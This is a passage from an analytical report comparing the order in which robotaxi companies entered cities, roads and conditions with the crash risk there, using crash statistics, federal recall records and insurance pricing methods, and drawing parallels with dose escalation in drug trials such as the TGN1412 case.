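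The last step adjusts for where in the city the robotaxis drive. The researchers divide the city into small areas and weight each area's human crash rate by the robotaxis' mileage there:

benchmark = Σ (share of robotaxi miles in area i × human crash rate in area i)

Suppose humans have 8 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving downtown. Their citywide rate is 3.2. If a robotaxi company does three-fifths of its driving downtown, its benchmark is 5.6. A fleet with 4 crashes per million miles would look worse than human drivers on the first figure and better on the second. (These numbers are invented.)

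The adjustment also means that a city's benchmark describes the streets Waymo serves there, weighted by how much it uses them, rather than the city as a whole. If Waymo had chosen quieter neighbourhoods in Atlanta, the city would rank as safer.

Waymo still cannot adjust its comparison for time of day, because the state mileage records are annual averages. The human drivers also include drunk drivers and people in old cars. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims that partly addresses this by comparing its robotaxis with cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Over 25 million miles, the robotaxis had 90 percent fewer claims for bodily injury.

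Robotaxis also often travel empty, which leaves fewer people to hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared driverless crashes from all US operators with human ones. Someone was hurt in 28 percent of the driverless crashes and 66 percent of the human ones, but the driverless share rose to 44 percent when the robotaxi had passengers. Empty cars explain about 42 percent of the gap between driverless and human crashes. Jang compared only the severity of crashes that happened, so the result doesn't show how much of Waymo's lower injury rate comes from empty cars. Waymo points out that its airbags open whether or not anyone is inside, and that its airbag crashes are down by as much as its injury crashes.

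### Five cities compared

Waymo publishes separate crash rates for five cities, covering 271 million rider-only miles (miles with no human driver in the car) through June 2026. The table gives the number of crashes with any reported injury per million miles.

| City | Driverless rides for the public | Human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 2020 | 1.95 | 0.56 | −1.39 |
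| San Francisco | 2022 | 6.71 | 0.67 | −6.04 |
| Los Angeles | 2024 | 2.49 | 0.86 | −1.63 |
| Austin | 2025 | 3.25 | 0.52 | −2.73 |
| Atlanta | 2025 | 6.44 | 0.81 | −5.63 |

Waymo does not compare these rates with the order in which it expanded. The values of Kendall's tau below were calculated for this report from Waymo's published figures, using all ten pairs of cities.

| Measure of risk, per million miles | Pairs out of order | Tau |
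|---|---|---|
| Human crashes with any injury | 3 | 0.4 |
| Human crashes with serious injury or death | 3 | 0.4 |
| Human crashes in which an airbag opened | 2 | 0.6 |
| Waymo crashes with any injury | 4 | 0.2 |
| Waymo crashes in which an airbag opened | 9 | −0.8 |
| Added risk (Waymo minus human crashes with any injury) | 7 | −0.4 |

Waymo's order of cities agrees moderately well with their order by human drivers' injury crash rates, with a rank correlation of 0.4. All three mismatched pairs involve San Francisco, and the two orders would have matched if Waymo had launched there last. But a random order of five cities would score at least 0.4 about 24 percent of the time, so this isn't good evidence that Waymo was following risk. One mismatch also depends on the small difference between the rates in San Francisco (6.71) and Atlanta (6.44).

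Waymo's own injury rates give a tau of 0.2, and a random order would give one at least that high 41 percent of the time. Even the ranking of cities by injury rate is doubtful, because the Austin rate comes from about 11 crashes and the Atlanta rate from about 7. If Waymo's true injury rate were identical in all five cities, chance would produce differences this large nearly one time in five. Human drivers have more than three times as many injury crashes per mile in San Francisco as in Phoenix, while Waymo has only about 20 percent more, so streets that are more dangerous for human drivers may not be much more dangerous for Waymo.

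The airbag result of −0.8 is weak evidence of a pattern, because the rates range only from 0.23 to 0.32 and Atlanta's is based on about two crashes. If the pattern is real, better software is a likely cause. Waymo pools all its driverless miles, so the totals for Phoenix and San Francisco, unlike Atlanta's, include years of older software.

Tau is negative for added risk because Waymo began in the city where it prevents the fewest injury crashes per mile. San Francisco, the city that is out of order on the human measure, accounts for about 500 of the 841 injury crashes that Waymo estimates it has prevented. In hindsight, starting there would have been better, but nobody knew in 2020 how well the cars would perform. If they had crashed twice as often as people, San Francisco's high human crash rate would have given it the largest increase in injuries, just as it now gives it the largest reduction.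 A firm that doesn't yet know whether its product is safer than a human driver has good reason to start where human drivers rarely crash.

Five cities are too few to settle the question. With so few, tau must reach 0.8 before a random order would have less than a 5 percent chance of producing a value that high. With all 14 of Waymo's cities, a tau of about 0.35 would be enough, but Waymo has driven too few miles in most of the newer ones for comparison. Waymo also says it has not driven far enough to compare fatal crashes. A single figure per city also hides the order in which Waymo entered different parts of the city. The Phoenix average combines the quiet suburbs where Waymo began with the denser districts it added later, so the setting it entered first was probably safer than the table suggests.

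### The insurance institute's check

IIHS researchers reached a similar overall result using crash reports that robotaxi companies filed with NHTSA from 2021 to 2024. They removed duplicates and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. About 22 percent of the 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged met that standard. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, 68 percent fewer per mile than human drivers in the same places. Their rate of crashes with injuries was 81 percent lower, close to Waymo's own figure of 82 percent.

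IIHS found that Waymo had 76 percent fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix, 71 percent fewer in Los Angeles, 35 percent fewer in San Francisco and 4 percent more in Austin. The Austin result could easily be chance, because Waymo had only limited operations there during the study and the four cities together had only 64 crashes.

The San Francisco result is harder to explain, because Waymo's data show 90 percent fewer injury crashes there. Part of the explanation is that IIHS also counted crashes that only damaged property. Robotaxis carry expensive sensors, so even a minor collision can exceed the damage threshold for a police report. The two datasets also cover different years. Together, the datasets suggest that Waymo's cars had many minor collisions on San Francisco's crowded streets but rarely hurt anyone.

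Ranking the four cities by IIHS's percentages gives a tau of 0.67, with only San Francisco and Los Angeles out of order. Waymo's percentages for injury crashes in the same cities give a tau of 0. Whether Waymo went first to the places where its cars compare best with human drivers therefore depends on whether crashes without injuries are counted.

### Cruise and the hardest city first

Waymo started in the Phoenix suburb of Chandler, but Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, started in San Francisco. It began offering residents driverless rides there in early 2022, in a handful of cars at night, according to Fortune (2022). Later that year it opened a service in Chandler that covered just five blocks, AZ Big Media reported. Cruise's co-founder Kyle Vogt had argued in 2017 that San Francisco's streets produced difficult situations far more often than suburban ones, so Cruise would learn more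 per mile there. He also argued that a company that got its cars working in the hardest city first could expand faster afterwards.

The early crash figures were poor. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, compared crashes per million miles in San Francisco, excluding freeways:

| Fleet in San Francisco | Miles | Crashes | Crashes per million miles |
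|---|---|---|---|
| Uber drivers, 2020 | 139 million | 2,158 | 15.5 |
| Waymo, driverless | 995,000 | 14 | 14.1 |
| Cruise, driverless, free rides | 461,000 | 27 | 58.6 |
| Cruise, driverless, paid rides | 266,000 | 17 | 63.9 |

Chen and Shladover warned that the driverless samples were too small for firm conclusions about how safe the cars were compared with human drivers. Uber drivers may also have left minor crashes unreported, while the robotaxi companies had to report every crash. The gap between Waymo and Cruise is harder to dismiss, because both companies reported under the same federal rule and chance would almost never produce a difference that large. The two companies may still have driven at different hours and in different neighbourhoods. But if those differences don't explain most of the gap, the risk in a given setting depends heavily on which company's car is driving there,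 and no single ranking of cities by risk applies to every company.

How Cruise compares with human drivers also depends on the benchmark. Cruise had used a study of ride-hail drivers in San Francisco that found one crash every 15,414 miles, or about 65 per million. Its driverless cars crashed about as often as the drivers in that study, but four times as often as the drivers in Uber's reports. Chen and Shladover thought the San Francisco study might have counted some crashes twice, so the true human crash rate is probably somewhere between the two figures.

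On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi struck her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise halted driverless service in every city within days. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned in November, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

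The software fault, pulling over when the car should have stayed still, could also have existed in Chandler, but a car there would have had far fewer chances to end up with a pedestrian underneath it. Vogt was right that a dense city reveals problems faster, but it also puts more bystanders at risk while the company finds those problems.

The case is also relevant to the idea that firms enter dangerous settings because the harm falls on others. Cruise lost its entire business after one crash, so a serious injury was hugely damaging to the company too. Its managers still chose the harder city first, which suggests that they misjudged the risk or accepted it to learn faster.

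### Tesla in Texas and Florida

Tesla began its robotaxi service in Austin in 2025 with human safety monitors in the cars. By February 2026 it had reported 14 crashes there, about one every 57,000 miles, according to EVXL's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026). EVXL calculated that this was nine times the human rate if that rate includes only police-reported crashes, and 3.5 times if it also includes an estimate of unreported ones. Tesla's rate is 17.5 crashes per million miles, close to the 15.5 that Chen and Shladover found for Uber drivers in San Francisco. That comparison favors Tesla, though, because San Francisco's streets are harder to drive and Tesla had monitors on board to prevent crashes.

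Outsiders can learn little from the individual crash reports. Fortune (2026) explained that NHTSA lets companies withhold the description of a crash as confidential business information, and that Tesla does so.

Tesla has since reported better results for cars without monitors. In July 2026 its head of AI cited 380,000 such miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). This is weak evidence because, at Waymo's benchmark rate for Austin, human drivers would average about 1.2 injury crashes over that distance and would have none 29 percent of the time.

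Tesla's first robotaxi safety report, published in October, is much stronger evidence if its count is complete. A machine-written brief, DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026), put the total at 4.99 million kilometres (3.1 million miles) in seven cities in Texas, Florida and California. Tesla counted no injuries and no airbag deployments, and estimated that human drivers would have had nine injury crashes over the same distance. A fleet only as safe as human drivers would have no injury crashes over that distance about once in 8,000 tries. The brief did not separate miles with a monitor from miles without one, which matters because Tesla had announced its first million unsupervised miles only six weeks earlier (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*).

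Critics are not persuaded, and *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter article hostile to Tesla, argued in November that robotaxi crashes in the latest federal data had risen faster than miles. Both accounts could be true if the additional crashes were minor. Without mileage for each city, nobody outside Tesla can rank the cities in its expansion by risk, or check whether its cars were safer in Austin than in Dallas.

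### The motives behind each order

Technical readiness explains Waymo's early choices of where to operate better than revenue does. Waymo went to Phoenix before Los Angeles, although Los Angeles offered more potential revenue. Its early test service in San Francisco left out downtown, as Full Stack Economics' *This map perfectly explains why Waymo hasn't expanded faster* noted, even though people take the most Uber and Lyft rides there. Denver also fits this explanation, because Waymo brought a newer system there that its engineers had designed for harsh winters.

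Waymo probably chose San Francisco as its second city for the reasons it gave, a valuable market and harder problems to learn from, and because a rival had started carrying residents there weeks before Waymo's employees began riding. Readiness can't explain the choice, because other sunny cities with wide roads were available. Easy permission can't explain it either. California required several permits, and the city's supervisors unanimously refused Waymo a permit for offices and a car park, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo’s investments in San Francisco may be paying off*. Philipp Kampshoff, a McKinsey partner, told Tech Brew that Manhattan was probably the hardest place in the country for a robotaxi and also one of the most profitable. If that is true of dense cities generally, companies will tend to move into riskier cities for the revenue once their cars can cope there at all.

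By 2026 permission seems to have mattered more to Waymo. Six of the nine cities where it launched between January and September were in Texas or Florida, although those states have large, warm cities that would attract a robotaxi company anyway.

The wish to learn quickly best explains Cruise's choice of city, though testing close to its headquarters was also convenient. Tesla's choice is best explained by regulatory permission. Ashok Elluswamy, its head of AI, told analysts in October that regulatory approval was the key to deploying the Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi without a steering wheel, as fast as the company could build it. Claims Journal's *Tesla Aiming Sell Cybercab Robotaxis by End of Year Despite Federal Probe* (2026) reported that paid Cybercab rides had begun in Austin in September, with Dallas planned next. NHTSA opened an investigation within hours of the first rides because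 federal standards generally require manual controls. Austin's openness to robotaxis had little to do with safe streets. On Waymo's benchmark, human drivers there have about two-thirds more injury crashes per mile than in Phoenix.

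## Robotaxis: what recalls show about freeways, floods and school buses

A robotaxi company can expand without entering a new city by letting its cars drive faster, in worse weather or among unfamiliar road users. Each change widens the operating domain, which is the roads, areas, speeds and weather the company designed its driverless car to handle. City averages don't show these changes, but recalls give some idea of which ones went wrong. In the United States, a company that finds a safety defect must report it to NHTSA and fix it. Waymo owns its whole fleet, so its recalls consist of software updates and new limits on where the cars may go. Waymo writes its own recall reports, and NHTSA publishes them.

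| Recall filed | What Waymo had added | Failure | Vehicles | Reported harm | Remedy and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Austin and Atlanta, 2025 | Passing stopped school buses | 3,067 | No collisions | Software update by 17 November 2025; more violations followed |
| May 2026 | San Antonio, February 2026 | Slowing but not stopping for floodwater | 3,791 | None listed; the car was empty | Limits on driving where floods are likely; no final fix in the May filing |
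| June 2026 | Freeways, November 2025 | Entering construction zones | 3,871 | None listed | Software update in June; cars entered closed lanes again from October |
| November 2026 | Freeways, November 2025 | Driving in closed lanes | 4,488 | No collisions or injuries | No freeway driving until Waymo has a fix |
| November 2026 | Nothing new | Misjudging an officer's directions | 4,488 | One collision | Software update by 6 November; too early to judge |

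Four of the five faults appeared in a city or on a type of road that Waymo had opened less than a year earlier, although both freeway recalls concern much the same problem. This pattern is weaker evidence than it would be if Waymo had been expanding slowly, because the company opened nine cities between January and September 2026 and a fault could easily appear somewhere new by chance.

### Freeways

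Waymo was ready to carry riders on freeways in November 2025, about five years after it opened its city service in Phoenix to everyone. Whether it was more cautious to start on city streets depends on the measure of risk. Freeways have no junctions and few pedestrians or cyclists, so drivers generally crash less often per mile there. But the crashes tend to be worse, because a car's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed. A car has about 4.7 times as much energy at 65 mph as at 30 mph.

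Suppose, using invented numbers, that city streets have 4 crashes per million miles, of which 1 percent are serious, and freeways have 1, of which 3 percent are serious. Freeways then have fewer crashes per mile and slightly fewer serious ones (0.03 per million miles against 0.04), although each crash is more likely to be serious. If 5 percent of freeway crashes were serious, freeways would have more serious crashes per mile than city streets. Waymo leaves freeways out of its human benchmark, so its published comparison can't show which case applies to robotaxis.

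NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) begins with incidents in Phoenix, where one Waymo on 11 April 2026 and five more on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars detected and responded to closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a lane closure into active roadworks. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much weight to avoiding another hazard. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. Phoenix and San Francisco were the company's first two cities, so it had years of experience in both, but mostly on roads other than freeways.

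Waymo began installing new software on 16 June and resumed freeway service from 25 June. The next reported incidents began about three months later. Eight Waymos entered closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more did so on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from the state's freeways on 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes the two incidents behind the decision. In one, three Waymos entered a construction closure on Highway 101. In the other, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280.

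Waymo then stopped driving on freeways everywhere. In California, this was its second freeway halt of the year, as Potter noted in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026), though other reports count 15 areas.

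Neither the April measures nor the June update therefore kept the cars out of closed lanes, though they may have made such entries rarer. The June recall report lists 13 cases over 38 days in spring, and the November report lists 11 over 40 days in autumn. Waymo hasn't said how many freeway miles its cars drove in either period, so the counts can't show whether the cars improved. Nobody was hurt in the autumn incidents, but the people most at risk were road workers, who had no car to protect them and hadn't chosen to take part.

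### A flood in San Antonio

Waymo admitted its first public riders in San Antonio in February 2026. On 20 April, an empty Waymo there came to a flooded road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impassable and slowed down, but kept going. That day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to bar its whole fleet from faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was high. It decided on a recall four days later.

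This remedy narrows the operating domain but doesn't change how the car responds to deep water. It relies on Waymo to predict which roads will flood, and the recall report contains no evidence on how good those predictions are. NHTSA reminded the company that it still had to describe a final remedy.

The flood is a good example of learning from a small harm, since one empty car in one city led Waymo to change the limits for 3,791 vehicles. But the order of launches did little to help, because Waymo had opened San Antonio on the same day as three other cities, including Houston, which is also prone to flooding. If a heavier storm had flooded roads across Texas, cars in several cities could have made the same mistake before anyone learned from the first.

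### School buses in Atlanta and Austin

The school bus failures were also discovered in recently opened cities. On 22 September 2025, a few months after Waymo launched in Atlanta, one of its cars there stopped for a school bus and then drove around it, past the extended stop arm, while children were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. In its opening summary, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), it judged that earlier similar incidents were likely because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

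In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the fault to a software release of 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. Its cars already had a feature that made them move out of the way of buses. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, and some cars that had stopped for a school bus drove on because the software wrongly calculated that they were blocking it. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations for this between 25 September and 14 November. The new cities did not cause the fault, and opening them one at a time offered no protection, because the release went to old and new cities alike.

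Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November, but the violations continued. Austin's school district reported five more in November after the company said it had made software changes, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. The district asked Waymo to stop driving near schools at pick-up and drop-off times until the cars could obey the law. Waymo refused, saying its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers.

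The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, described a later violation with a different cause in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026 a Waymo in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus, and its system prompted a remote worker in Michigan to say whether the bus had its signals on. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Better detection of school buses would not have prevented this, because the car had already stopped for the bus and drove on after a person gave the wrong answer. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so human drivers on that street were breaking the same rule.

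In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall's remedy worked, for 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified occurred after Waymo finished the software update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The Austin school district had documented 19 school bus violations, and schools in Atlanta had documented six. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to the blog Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). If so, the company may have solved the problem in the spring, although schools have been closed for part of the time since then. NHTSA has not yet decided whether the original remedy was inadequate.

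No child was hurt in the school bus incidents that Waymo reported in its recall. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) covers the only injury in these federal investigations, to a child whom a Waymo struck in Santa Monica. Public driverless rides had been available in the Los Angeles area for nearly two years by then, so the crash doesn't fit a pattern of harm in places where service is new.

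### Which hazards a ranking would have caught

In 2025 a planner with no robotaxi data could have marked freeways as risky for their speed, and central Texas for its flash floods. A ranking based only on human crash rates would have been less useful. It might have put freeways early in the rollout, since people crash there less often per mile, and it would have been little help in predicting how a driverless car behaves in deep water. Speed explains why a mistake on a freeway could be deadly, but not why the cars made mistakes there. They failed to understand signs and cones, a problem a planner would have found only by testing them around closures.

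No ranking of cities would have caught the school bus fault, because it came from an update to the whole fleet. A ranking that treated school pick-up as a separate setting might have helped, since the people at risk are children on foot. Austin's school district asked for roughly this. Keeping cars away from schools at pick-up time would have prevented violations there, whether the software or a remote worker caused them, though it would have meant fewer rides.

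The other November recall also had little to do with expansion. It followed a collision in which a Waymo was following an officer's directions at an intersection when something temporarily blocked the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Police direct traffic in every city, so Waymo could not have avoided the problem by launching in cities in a different order.

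### Counting failures without a rate

Recalls record how often a car failed but not how often it had the chance to fail. In its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. The 12 citations would mean a violation rate above 1 percent if they came from 1,000 encounters, but about one in 8,000 if they came from 100,000. NHTSA has kept even the total number of incidents confidential, so outsiders can't compare Waymo with human drivers or Austin with Phoenix.

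The concentration of reports in Austin could also be misleading. Jang's insurance paper, discussed below, estimates that Waymo drove about six times as many miles in Phoenix as in Austin between June 2025 and April 2026. If its cars had illegally passed school buses at the same rate per mile in both cities, Austin's 19 violations would imply about 120 in Phoenix. The published reports list none there. The cars may have met fewer school buses in Phoenix, but Austin may also have detected more of its violations. The Austin bus in the January incident had cameras that film passing cars, and a district with such cameras will find violations that others miss.

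The fleet in Waymo's recall reports grew by 46 percent between December 2025 and November 2026, so incidents would have risen by about that much even if each car had stayed equally safe. The number of recalls depends partly on how hard a company looks for faults. Waymo found the first known case of the school bus fault through its own monitoring. A less careful company might have missed it and had fewer recalls.

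Finally, a recall can be a sign that a staged rollout worked. Waymo's limited freeway service exposed faults without anyone being hurt, before the company offered freeway rides in every city. But staging helps only if the company fixes a fault before expanding again, and Waymo resumed freeway service twice in 2026 before it had solved the problem.

### Crediting a safety record to a new setting

By February 2026 Waymo had driven 200 million rider-only miles. Insurers have to decide how much of such a record should count when a company enters a city where it has never driven. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, adapted a standard insurance method to this problem. The method estimates a city's crash rate by mixing the city's own record with the average across all cities:

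estimate = Z × own rate + (1 − Z) × average rate

Z = w / (w + K)

Here w is the number of miles driven in the city, and K is the number of miles at which the city's own record gets half the weight. K is large when random variation within cities is large compared with the real differences between them.

Jang applied this to 648 Waymo crashes in four cities, counting every crash that companies had to report to NHTSA, regardless of fault. Phoenix got a weight of 0.46 with about 47 million miles, and Austin got 0.12 with about 7 million. Austin's own rate was 10.2 crashes per million miles, but its estimate was 6.1, close to the four-city average of 5.6. The published weights imply that K is about 56 million miles, so after a million miles in a new city, the local record would count for less than 2 percent of the estimate.

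This means only that the local record is still too limited to replace the other cities' record, which may itself be a poor guide. Jang also tried giving more weight to cities with similar road layouts, pedestrian activity and past crashes. This predicted each city from the other three no better than treating all cities as interchangeable. In Jang's simulations, it took about twelve cities to reliably detect an advantage from the weighting.

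On Jang's measure, Phoenix and Austin are the most similar pair among the four cities, with a score of 0.91 out of 1, yet Austin's crash rate is 3.5 times as high as Phoenix's. Some of that gap is probably an error in the mileage, because Jang divided the miles according to each city's share of Waymo's driving since it began. That method is likely to give a newer city like Austin too few miles, which raises its crash rate. Waymo's injury crash rates in the two cities are nearly equal, so its record may carry over between cities better for injuries than for minor crashes.

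Jang's forecasts for new cities need more caution. The middle estimates for Miami, Denver and Boston run from 0.7 to 1.2 crashes per million miles, while all four existing cities have rates of at least 2.9. The formula for new cities omits the model's adjustment for software version, which would multiply the rate by about six for the version involved in about 99 percent of the recorded crashes.

The method also doesn't test whether a record on city streets predicts safety on freeways. Jang warns that the measure of similarity may miss new kinds of failure around construction zones and emergency vehicles, where Waymo's freeway problems arose. A car can drive millions of miles on city streets without meeting a closed freeway ramp. To show with 95 percent confidence that its cars fail at fewer than one closure in 1,000, a company would need about 3,000 closures in a row without a failure. It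 can gather that evidence only on freeways, on a test track or in a simulation that reproduces them well.

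## Drug trials: an order of exposure set by rule

Robotaxi companies mostly choose for themselves which cities and roads to drive in first. A drug company has much less freedom before approval. Before anyone takes the drug, a regulator and an ethics committee must clear the company's plans for who will receive it, in what order and at what dose.

The US Code of Federal Regulations' *Phases of an investigation* divides human testing of a new drug into three phases, which usually run in order but may overlap. In phase 1, researchers give the drug to people for the first time, mainly to learn how the body handles it and which side effects appear as the dose rises. In phase 2, they test whether it works against a particular disease and look for common short-term side effects. In phase 3, they assess its overall benefits and risks in a larger group.

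| Phase | Who takes part | Usual number | Side effects it would probably reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Healthy volunteers or patients | 20 to 80 | 1 in 27 or more common |
| 2 | Patients with the disease | Up to several hundred | 1 in 100 or more common |
| 3 | Patients with the disease | Several hundred to several thousand | 1 in 1,000 or more common |

The last column shows how common a side effect must be, by calculation, to have a 95 percent chance of appearing at least once in a trial of 80, 300 or 3,000 people if everyone takes the drug. Real trials detect less, because many participants get a placebo or an older drug, and because researchers can't tell from one heart attack among 3,000 people whether the drug caused it. But testing in this order keeps the number of people exposed small while researchers know least about the drug.

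### Raising the dose

Within phase 1, researchers start with a low dose and raise it in steps. In cancer trials they are usually looking for the maximum tolerated dose, the highest one with an acceptable risk of severe side effects. Most use a procedure called 3+3, which Jaki, Clive and Weir (2013), in *Principles of dose finding studies in cancer*, set out as a simple set of rules:

- If none of the first three patients at a dose has a severe side effect, the next three get a higher dose.
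- If one of the three has a severe side effect, three more patients get the same dose. The dose then rises only if none of those three has one.
- If two or more patients at a dose have severe side effects, the trial stops.

Here is how the rules would work on some invented results:

| Dose | Severe side effects in the first three patients | In the next three | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mg | 0 | Not needed | Raise the dose |
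| 20 mg | 1 | 0 | Raise the dose |
| 35 mg | 2 | Not treated | Stop |

The researchers would normally name 20 mg, the dose below the one that stopped the trial, as the maximum tolerated dose. They would have treated 12 patients, three of whom had severe side effects. Since the risk rises with the dose, the order of exposure matches the order of risk exactly, with a Kendall's tau of 1.

A perfect order doesn't make the conclusion reliable. One severe side effect in six patients is consistent with a true risk anywhere from 0.4 to 64 percent. If the true risk at a dose is p, the chance that the 3+3 rules allow researchers to go higher is

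(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)⁵

The trial has a 17 percent chance of moving on to a higher dose after testing one that severely harms half of all patients. It has a 9 percent chance of stopping at a dose that severely harms only a tenth of them.

The continual reassessment method makes better use of the results. Researchers begin with a curve that links dose to risk and update the whole curve after each group of patients, so what happens at one dose also changes the estimates for the others. Wheeler, Mander and colleagues (2019), in *How to design a dose-finding study using the continual reassessment method*, describe a leukaemia trial that used this curve:

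risk at a dose = 1 / (1 + e^−(3 + a × d))

Each dose has its own fixed value of d, a negative number chosen so that the curve matches the researchers' initial guesses when a is 1. A smaller a means a higher risk at every dose. The researchers start with a probability distribution for a and use Bayes' rule to revise it after each group. They then give the next group the dose whose estimated risk is closest to a target, which was 33 percent in this trial.

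| Dose (mg per m² of body surface per day) | Guessed risk | Patients treated | Severe side effects | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 3 | 0 | 6% |
| 1 | 10% | 0 | – | 12% |
| 3 | 15% | 3 | 1 | 17% |
| 5 | 33% | 12 | 4 | 36% |
| 6 | 50% | 0 | – | 53% |

After the first three patients had no severe side effects, the model's recommended dose jumped straight to the highest level. The researchers thought this was too fast and chose 3 mg instead. They eventually settled on 5 mg after treating six patients at lower doses. Wheeler and colleagues calculate that the 3+3 design would have put nine patients below that dose and no more than six on it.

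This matters to the patients, because a dose that is too low probably won't help them. Jaki and colleagues report that 35 percent of patients in 3+3 trials get the best dose, compared with 55 percent in trials that update a model. Yet *Phase I clinical trial designs in oncology* (Li, Zhou and Yan, 2024) found that 74 percent of the cancer trials it reviewed from 2020 to 2022 still used 3+3, and only about 10 percent used a model. Many doctors see the models as black boxes.

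Model-based designs don't always outperform the 3+3 rules. In *The continual reassessment method for phase I clinical trial design*, Hinsley (2019) simulated trials with only three doses. The 3+3 rules found the right dose 46 percent of the time, while the continual reassessment method found it 36 to 49 percent of the time, depending on the initial guesses and group size.

### The TGN1412 trial

On 13 March 2006, a research company in London gave people the first doses of TGN1412, an antibody that stimulates the immune system. Six healthy men received the drug and two received a placebo, with infusions 10 minutes apart. Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues (2006), who treated the victims, described what happened in *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody*. Severe headaches began 50 to 90 minutes after the men's infusions, and within 95 minutes all six who got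 the drug had lower back pain. Within 16 hours they were critically ill, with failing lungs and kidneys. All six survived, but two needed intensive organ support, one for 8 days and the other for 16.

By the time the first man felt ill, staff had given the drug to most of the others. Each of the six developed symptoms within two hours of his dose, so a two-hour gap between doses would probably have limited the injuries to one man.

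The dose had looked cautious because it was 500 times lower than one that had proved safe in animals, according to Pharmaceutical Technology. The Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007) says the drug's developer told the ethics committee that the risk of a dangerous immune reaction was low but could not be excluded. The regulator's medical assessor did not question the interval between volunteers, and the committee did not question a plan to dose eight people within two hours.

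The Society recommended that researchers justify the interval between one participant and the next in every first trial in people, and that they keep healthy volunteers out of high-risk trials. European regulators issued a guideline in 2007 and revised it after a volunteer died in a French trial in 2016, according to *Reviewing the role of healthy volunteer studies in drug development*.

The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017) now expects researchers to give the drug to one person first, sometimes alongside one person on placebo. They then wait, review the results and treat the rest of the group. They must review each group's results before starting the next group. In healthy volunteers, one serious reaction stops the dosing, as do severe but less serious reactions in two members of the same group. Companies can skip the one-person start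 if they give a scientific reason.

In a recent trial of a hormone drug, researchers first treated two people in each group of eight, one with the drug and one with a placebo, and waited 24 hours before treating the other six. They then collected at least 14 days of safety data before raising the dose (*A long-acting octreotide analog formed by conjugation with a peptide linker*, 2026).

A waiting period protects people only from harm that appears before it ends. The European Medicines Agency gives the example of a trial that requires 48 hours of data before raising the dose, and a serious problem that appears on the seventh day. It advises researchers to keep reviewing earlier groups as the trial goes on.

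### Patients with the most to gain

New cancer drugs usually go first to people with advanced cancer whose other treatments have failed, partly because many of these drugs are too toxic to give to healthy people. A patient with no good treatment left also has less to lose from an experimental drug and might gain from it. If physical risk alone set the order, healthy young adults would always go first and the very sick last.

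The acceptable level of harm changes too. Cancer researchers often look for a dose that causes severe side effects in 20 to 35 percent of patients, as Wheeler and colleagues note, whereas a single serious reaction would stop a trial in healthy volunteers. Starting with people who have late-stage cancer makes sense if the aim is to limit added risk, but the results can be harder to apply because these people may react differently from the healthier patients who take the drug later.

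Covid vaccines also went early to people whom researchers would normally approach with caution. When Britain began vaccinating in December 2020, care-home residents, people over 80 and the staff who looked after them were among the first in line. The programme then worked down through the age groups. Frail people in their eighties are more vulnerable to side effects from many medicines, but they had the most to gain because they were far more likely to die of Covid. The large adult trials had already included older people, although few were as frail as those in care homes.

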